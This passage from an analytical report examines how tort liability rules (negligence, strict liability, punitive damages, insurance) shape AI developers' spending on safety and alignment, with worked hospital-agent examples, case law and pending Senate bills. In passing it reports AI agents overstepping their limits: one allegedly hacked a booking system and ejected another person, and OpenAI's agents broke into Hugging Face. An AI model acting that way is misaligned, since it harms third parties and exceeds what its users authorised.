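| Autonomous: the airline in effect called its chatbot a separate entity | Ordinary reasonable care, with no exemption | *Moffatt* | Canadian small-claims tribunal |
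| Not autonomous: the software followed rules that a person wrote | The programmer's knowledge counts as the company's | *Quoine* | Singapore's highest court; final |

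## What the rulings do to developers' incentives

A damages award compensates someone for past harm, but it also influences developers that nobody has sued, because a company deciding how much to spend on safety will consider what it might otherwise have to pay. Safety spending includes alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend, but a company can often reduce its legal exposure more cheaply in other ways.

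### One risk under three rules

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that runs medicine dispensers in hospitals. There is a 5 per cent chance that it will dispense wrong doses and cause $100 million of harm, so the expected harm is $5 million. For $2 million, the developer can add a system that requires a pharmacist to approve unusual doses. This would cut the chance to 2 per cent and reduce the expected harm by $3 million. For another $1.5 million, the developer can fund research into why the agent sometimes ignores dose limits, which would eliminate the remaining $2 million of expected harm.

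Both are worth their cost. But nobody has tried this kind of research, so after an accident no expert could tell a court that a careful developer would have done it. The table shows the developer's total expected spending on precautions and damages.

| Legal rule | Neither measure | Confirmation system only | Both measures | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability, because a court holds the harm unforeseeable | $0 | $2 million | $3.5 million | Neither |
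| Negligence | $5 million | $2 million | $3.5 million | Confirmation system only |
| Strict liability | $5 million | $4 million | $3.5 million | Both |

In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed the negligence standard as a formula, under which a defendant is careless if B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If the precaution only reduces the probability of harm, P is the size of the reduction. Here B is $2 million and PL is 3 per cent of $100 million, or $3 million, so leaving out the confirmation system is careless. The system would have prevented three in five of these accidents, so patients could usually prove causation too. A developer that installs it has met the standard, and the patients bear the remaining $2 million of expected harm.

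Under strict liability the developer pays for every accident, so it gains by spending $1.5 million on research that avoids $2 million in damages, and the court doesn't need to know that the research was possible. This is the main advantage of strict liability for alignment, where developers usually know much more than judges about what might work.

*Walters* fits the negligence row, because the judge wanted evidence of a specific missing precaution. The EU's new directive is closer to strict liability for physical injuries. In *Garcia*, the defendants sought the result in the top row, but the judge refused it at the pleading stage.

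### Careful conduct and the amount of it

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the general argument in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. A court can decide whether a driver was going too fast, but it rarely asks whether the trip was worth making. Under negligence, careful drivers pay nothing for the accidents they still cause, so they have no reason to drive less. Under strict liability, they pay for those accidents too, so they make only the trips that are worth the full cost.

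For an AI developer, the equivalent of an extra trip is releasing another agent or deploying the same one in another hundred hospitals. If the dispenser agent would earn $3 million before safety spending, a developer facing negligence liability would install the confirmation system, make $1 million and leave patients with $2 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer's costs would be $3.5 million, so it would drop the release. Society would be $1 million better off without the agent, provided hospitals value it at no more than they pay.

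Hospitals and patients may well value the agent at much more than its developer earns from it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created. If hospitals and patients gained a further $10 million from the agent, strict liability would have stopped a release worth $9.5 million to society. This is a serious objection to strict liability, but excusing developers from paying for harm is a badly targeted subsidy because it helps the most dangerous products most.

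Shavell's argument also applies to victims and users. A hospital that knows the developer will always pay has less reason to check doses itself. Courts can correct this by reducing damages for careless claimants, but Shavell showed that no liability rule can give both sides the right incentive to limit how much they engage in a risky activity.

American courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI developers without legislation. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo expects courts to reject it if they see AI as socially useful. He adds that negligence law can still push companies to improve testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

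### Developers that cannot pay

The table assumes that the developer can pay $100 million. If it has only $30 million, it can lose no more than that, however many patients it injures. With neither measure in place, a 5 per cent chance of losing $30 million is an expected loss of $1.5 million. The confirmation system alone costs $2 million, so the developer buys neither measure under either negligence or strict liability. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article.

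Strict liability can even lead a developer to buy less safety than negligence would. For a developer with $50 million, doing nothing has an expected cost of $2.5 million. Under negligence, the $2 million confirmation system removes all liability, so it is worth buying. Under strict liability, the developer would still face a 2 per cent chance of losing everything, which raises the expected cost of buying the system to about $3 million, so it does nothing. In this example, the research is worth funding under strict liability only if the developer has at least $75 million.

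Dividing fault has a similar effect on companies that can pay in full. The jury in *Benavides* assigned Tesla 33 per cent of the fault. A developer that expected to pay a third of $100 million would face an exposure of about $1.7 million, less than the cost of the confirmation system. That exposure would fall further if jurors moved an AI system's share of the blame to victims or users, as mock jurors have done. In *Benavides*, punitive damages more than offset the reduction from dividing fault, raising Tesla's total bill to nearly twice the victims' losses.

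Many people with small losses never sue. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent for a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class, who is unlikely to have hired a lawyer. If an airline's chatbot misleads 2,000 customers and costs each C$650, the total harm is C$1.3 million, but the airline may pay only about C$800 if just one customer goes to a tribunal.

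### Character.AI's settlement and bankruptcy

In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and similar suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not publish the terms. The settlement imposed a cost on the defendants, but it did not show other developers how much a court would award or which precautions would have been enough.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the company's chief executive, who more broadly blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Litigation was therefore one of several causes, but neither explanation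 specifies how much it contributed.

The sale shows how a company's technology can outlast its ability to pay. Disney offered $20 million for a perpetual licence to Character.AI's intellectual property. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) mentions an agreement with Disney dated 18 September, more than three weeks before the bankruptcy filing. In the notice, the company also asks the court to approve a sale "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". A buyer on those terms generally takes the assets without the lawsuits, and people with unpaid claims must share the money the sale raises. *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (Dent, 2026) names the buyer as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a little-known company.

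Buying a business free and clear of existing claims does not always protect the buyer. General Motors sold its business this way in 2009, but in 2016 a federal appeals court let owners of cars with faulty ignition switches sue the new company. It did so because the old company had known or should have known about the defect and had not told the owners that the sale would affect their claims.

Most of the money had left Character Technologies long before it went bankrupt. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire its founders, and much of that went to investors. People who expect to be paid before the first claim arrives have little financial reason to prevent the harm. Garcia's decision to sue Google and the founders as well therefore mattered for deterrence, because others besides the company that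 ran the app had profited from it.

### Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

To address harm too large for any company to pay for, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should treat developing the most advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, and hold developers strictly liable. He considers negligence too narrow because a developer may take every precaution a court could identify and still release a dangerous system.

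The Restatement's current test for abnormally dangerous activities, which carry strict liability, requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. It also excludes activities in common use. Many people use chatbots, so a claimant would have to persuade the court to focus on training advanced models, which few companies do. A developer would also escape this kind of strict liability if it convinced the court that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

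Strict liability alone can't make a developer pay in full for a disaster that bankrupts it or leaves no working courts. Weil would therefore add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. Suppose a release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $100 million. The same fault has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor incident that costs $10 million. To make the developer bear the $100 million in expected harm, a court would have to order $1 billion in punitive damages after the minor incident, because the incident has only a 1 in 10 chance of happening.

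The punitive award in this example is 100 times the compensatory damages. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit ratio to compensatory damages will satisfy the Constitution. At nine to one, the award would be $90 million, and the developer would expect to pay only $9 million of the $100 million. The Court has also forbidden juries to punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not in the case. A statute that announced Weil's formula in advance might fare better, because part of the Court's concern is that defendants have fair notice of the penalty. The calculation would still depend on the chance of disaster, which nobody can measure well. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the award would be ten times too large.

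Weil's method also depends on someone suing over the minor incident. The Hugging Face intrusion seems like the right kind of case, because it caused limited loss but revealed a larger danger. However, Hugging Face praised OpenAI's help instead of suing the company.

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. If the hospital agent's developer had to insure the full $100 million, an insurer might charge a premium of $5 million with neither measure in place, $2 million with the confirmation system and almost nothing with both. The developer would buy both measures even if it had only $30 million of its own. This works only if the insurer can judge the research, which a court could not. An insurer is somewhat better placed than a court because it can send engineers before the release and raise the premium if they are not satisfied.

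Insurers may be unwilling to cover AI developers. They base prices on past losses, and new AI systems have short loss records. One faulty model update can also injure customers of thousands of companies on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen separately. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Even with willing insurers, a developer with $30 million could insure against losses larger than its assets, but no insurance market could cover the $1 trillion kind of loss that led Weil to propose punitive damages.

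Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest to fit into his scheme. They often charge nothing, so they cannot raise prices to cover an insurance premium, and they cannot withdraw copies after an accident. Strict liability might simply stop them from publishing. That would be a loss if the model is safe, but strict liability is meant to stop developers who cannot pay for the harm their models are likely to do. A compromise is to hold companies liable when they build open models into commercial products, as the EU directive does. This would not cover harm caused by people who download a model for their own use.

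### Avoiding tests that could become evidence

In *Garcia*, warnings from Google's own researchers supported the claim that the company had known of the danger. A lawyer might conclude that a company faces less legal risk if its researchers write fewer warnings.

Suppose the hospital agent's developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its agent ignores dose limits, and a $200,000 test would settle the question. If the developer tests, it expects to spend $1.2 million, which covers the test and a 50 per cent chance of needing the $2 million confirmation system. If the law punished only actual knowledge, the developer could skip the test and pay nothing.

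The usual reply is that liability for negligence depends on what the developer *should* have known. If a careful company would have run the test, a developer that skipped it is liable for what the test would have revealed. Its expected damages are then $2.5 million, half of the $5 million in the table, so testing is cheaper.

Liability for failing to test is not enough to encourage testing if claimants cannot prove that the developer should have tested. A company that tests creates reports that a court can order it to hand over, while a claimant suing a company that does not test must build a case without them. If only 40 per cent of claims against an untested developer succeed, its expected damages fall to $1 million and it is better off not testing. Such liability also gives developers no reason to run a new kind of test that no court would expect of a careful developer, and many of the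 most useful alignment evaluations are new.

Punitive damages usually depend on evidence that the defendant knowingly ignored a danger. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of paying them by staying ignorant of its system's dangers, unless the claimant can prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

Strict liability gives developers a better reason to test, as Shavell showed in a 1992 article on information about risk. The hospital agent's developer would expect to pay $2.5 million if it did nothing and about $2 million if it tested and then bought both measures where necessary. Another approach is to require testing. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a law that would make chatbot companies evaluate their products' safety for minors and publish the results.

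Repairs raise the same problem, because fixing a product can look like an admission. American federal courts do not let a claimant use a later repair to prove negligence, but they may admit it to prove control if the defendant disputes having any. A developer that insists it could not control its chatbot may therefore face evidence that it changed the chatbot a week after the accident. The Hamm court reasoned this way about the German beauty clinic.

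### Alignment or something cheaper

A company facing a lawsuit wants to reduce its liability, and alignment is only one way to do that. It can also add a disclaimer, filter certain answers, exclude children or make its business customers accept the loss.

A disclaimer is the cheapest precaution and usually protects people the least. *Walters* gave developers a reason to use prominent warnings, but a company cannot rely on warnings alone under the Hangzhou ruling or the EU directive.

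Filters and age limits prevent some harm, and if a $100,000 filter prevents as much as a $1 million training project, a developer should buy the filter. But someone has to think of the danger first. A filter that blocks talk of suicide won't stop a chatbot from encouraging a user to stop taking medication. Alignment research is most valuable against failures that nobody has anticipated, and claimants find it hardest to prove that a developer should have prevented those.

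*Garcia* may have increased developers' preference for visible features, because the product claims covered missing age checks but not the content of conversations. A developer with a limited budget and concerns about liability would therefore add age checks first. Negligence claims can still cover how the developer trained the model, but only if an expert can describe how it could have been trained better.

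Contracts can move the loss without reducing it. The developer could require each hospital to reimburse any damages it pays to patients. Patients could still sue the developer, because they never signed the contract, but the hospital would end up paying. If hospitals understood the risk, they would demand a lower price for the agent, and the developer would still gain from making the agent safer. Deployers often know less than developers about a model's weaknesses, so they may accept the clause without asking for a discount.

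Nguyen and colleagues regard the division of losses between developers and deployers as mainly a matter for contract law, since both are usually companies that can negotiate. They also cite a 2026 Colorado law that, in discrimination cases over automated decisions, divides fault between developers and deployers according to what each did wrong. The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill from the US Senate Judiciary Committee, would go further with a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". Such a rule helps a small clinic more than a large hospital group, which can protect itself.

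Even under strict liability, developers would probably fund too little alignment research, because their competitors also benefit from the results. If the dispenser research cost $6 million and saved each of five developers $2 million, it would save them $10 million together and be worth funding jointly. But a developer that funded it alone would lose $4 million, so each would prefer to wait for another to pay.

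### Evidence from other industries

Research on other products suggests that moderate liability can encourage innovation and very heavy liability can discourage it. In a 1993 article on American manufacturers, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that liability costs at the sample average increased spending on research and development, relative to sales, by 15 per cent, but that very high costs reduced it. A company that has to pay for accidents has a reason to design a safer product, until the cost makes it leave the market.

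Medical implants show how liability can spread to suppliers. Vitek, a small maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of plastic for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases, but it and other suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patenting of implants then fell by about a third compared with other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of plastics did not change significantly.

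A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model is in a similar position. It may earn a few thousand dollars a year from a start-up that makes a hospital app, and after Vitek's experience it might decide that the income is not worth the risk of a lawsuit. The rule on component makers in *Garcia* gives it some protection.

Reducing liability does not reliably increase innovation either. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found less patenting of medical devices in American states that limited doctors' liability, probably because doctors had less reason to pay for safer devices.

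Small aircraft are the standard example of the harm excessive liability can do. American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed lawsuits. Fuel prices, recessions and a large stock of used aircraft also reduced demand, so the fall cannot be attributed entirely to liability. In 1994 Congress barred most claims over aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely once an aircraft passed that age, apparently because pilots and owners took more care when they could not sue the manufacturer. This supports Shavell's point about victims, although a bereaved parent or a pedestrian has much less control over an AI system than a pilot has over an aircraft.

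Most of these studies count patents or research spending, which are imperfect measures of innovation and do not measure changes in public safety. AI developers can also fix a product after sale at much lower cost than implant makers can. The results are therefore better evidence of which effects to look for than of their likely size.

### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

Both companies changed their products after families sued them, but other pressures arrived at about the same time.

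| Company and date | Change | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, October 2024 | Stronger warnings that characters are not real, a reminder after an hour's use, and new limits on content for minors | Garcia sued the same week |
| Character.AI, December 2024 | A separate model for teenagers | Two Texas families sued |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | Parental controls for ChatGPT | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued; US regulators opened an inquiry |
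| Character.AI, November 2025 | No more open-ended chat for under-18s | More suits, the same regulatory inquiry, a new California law and a Senate bill to ban AI companions for minors |

The changes in late 2024 are the best evidence that litigation mattered, because fewer regulators were involved then. But the company announced the October changes at almost the same time as Garcia sued, so engineers must have started work on them earlier. The suit may have affected the announcement more than the decision to make the changes.

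The ban on open-ended chat was the most costly change, and the lawsuits alone do not explain it. Character.AI had been fighting *Garcia* for a year before it announced the ban, one day after senators introduced their bill. The announcement mentioned questions from regulators and the press. This suggests regulation made the difference, though a company with no pending lawsuits might have waited for the bill to pass.

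Companies sometimes change their products without any injury suit. Italy's regulator obtained changes from OpenAI in 2023. In April 2025, four months before the Raine suit, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because users complained publicly that it had become too flattering. In August 2025, Meta restricted its chatbots' conversations with teenagers after Reuters published its internal rules and a senator opened an inquiry. Publicity can also influence research. Galasso and Luo found that after news reports in 2009 about excessive radiation from medical scanners, companies developed more technology to reduce the dose.

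The effects of litigation and publicity are hard to separate because lawsuits generate much of the publicity. Raine's parents included his conversations with ChatGPT in their complaint, and reporters around the world quoted the conversations. A better comparison would follow companion apps with the same features, some sued and some not, and record which changed first.

Most of the changes in the table control who uses the product and for how long. But in October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had retrained its model with advice from more than 170 clinicians and reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. The retraining is closer to alignment work, although OpenAI chose how to measure the reduction.

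Despite the improvement, the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026 because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. That group also warns that companies can withdraw voluntary safety features that conflict with growth. An injunction or a statute would prevent this, but a settlement with secret terms does little to stop it.

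A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 2010 that product liability may not be worth its cost for widely sold products, because regulation and the risk of losing customers already encourage safety. They estimated that each dollar paid to a victim involves roughly another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. Their argument is weaker for AI than for cars, since customers cannot easily compare chatbots' safety and the United States has no AI regulator with powers like those of its road safety agency.

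### The Senate proposal on AI agents

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, put forward the AI Agent Accountability Act at the end of September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Several senators argued that civil and criminal liability would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that Hawley and Murphy had introduced the bill, but a day later LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* described only plans to introduce it.

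The bill would amend the federal anti-hacking statute, which normally requires proof of intent. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. This standard matches the negligence row in the hospital example. It would reward the confirmation system but not the research that no court could expect of a developer.

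Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes a different standard, under which developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk. If the final text requires knowledge of the risk, a developer that avoids testing its agents' hacking ability would be harder to convict or sue, so "should have known" would be better wording. One advantage of criminal penalties over damages is that an executive can go to prison even if the company has no money. Murphy has said executives should face that possibility.

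At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm recommended going further by giving people harmed by an agent's hacking their own right to sue under the statute. He also recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. Strict liability would then cover a hospital patient who died because an agent shut down the computers, but not the much more common case of a company losing data or money.

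Several of Hawley's Republican colleagues worried more about falling behind China. This is the innovation objection applied to national security, and it is strongest against rules that bind only American companies. Foreign developers that sell to Americans can also face American liability, but claimants may struggle to collect from them. The AI LEAD Act responds to this sort of problem by requiring foreign AI providers to register an agent. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill prescribes no particular safety steps and relies on liability to make developers choose their own.

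*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a narrower House bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that senators have also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That power would apply before anyone was injured, so it could reach a developer with only $30 million, which has little to fear from a $100 million judgment it could not pay in full.
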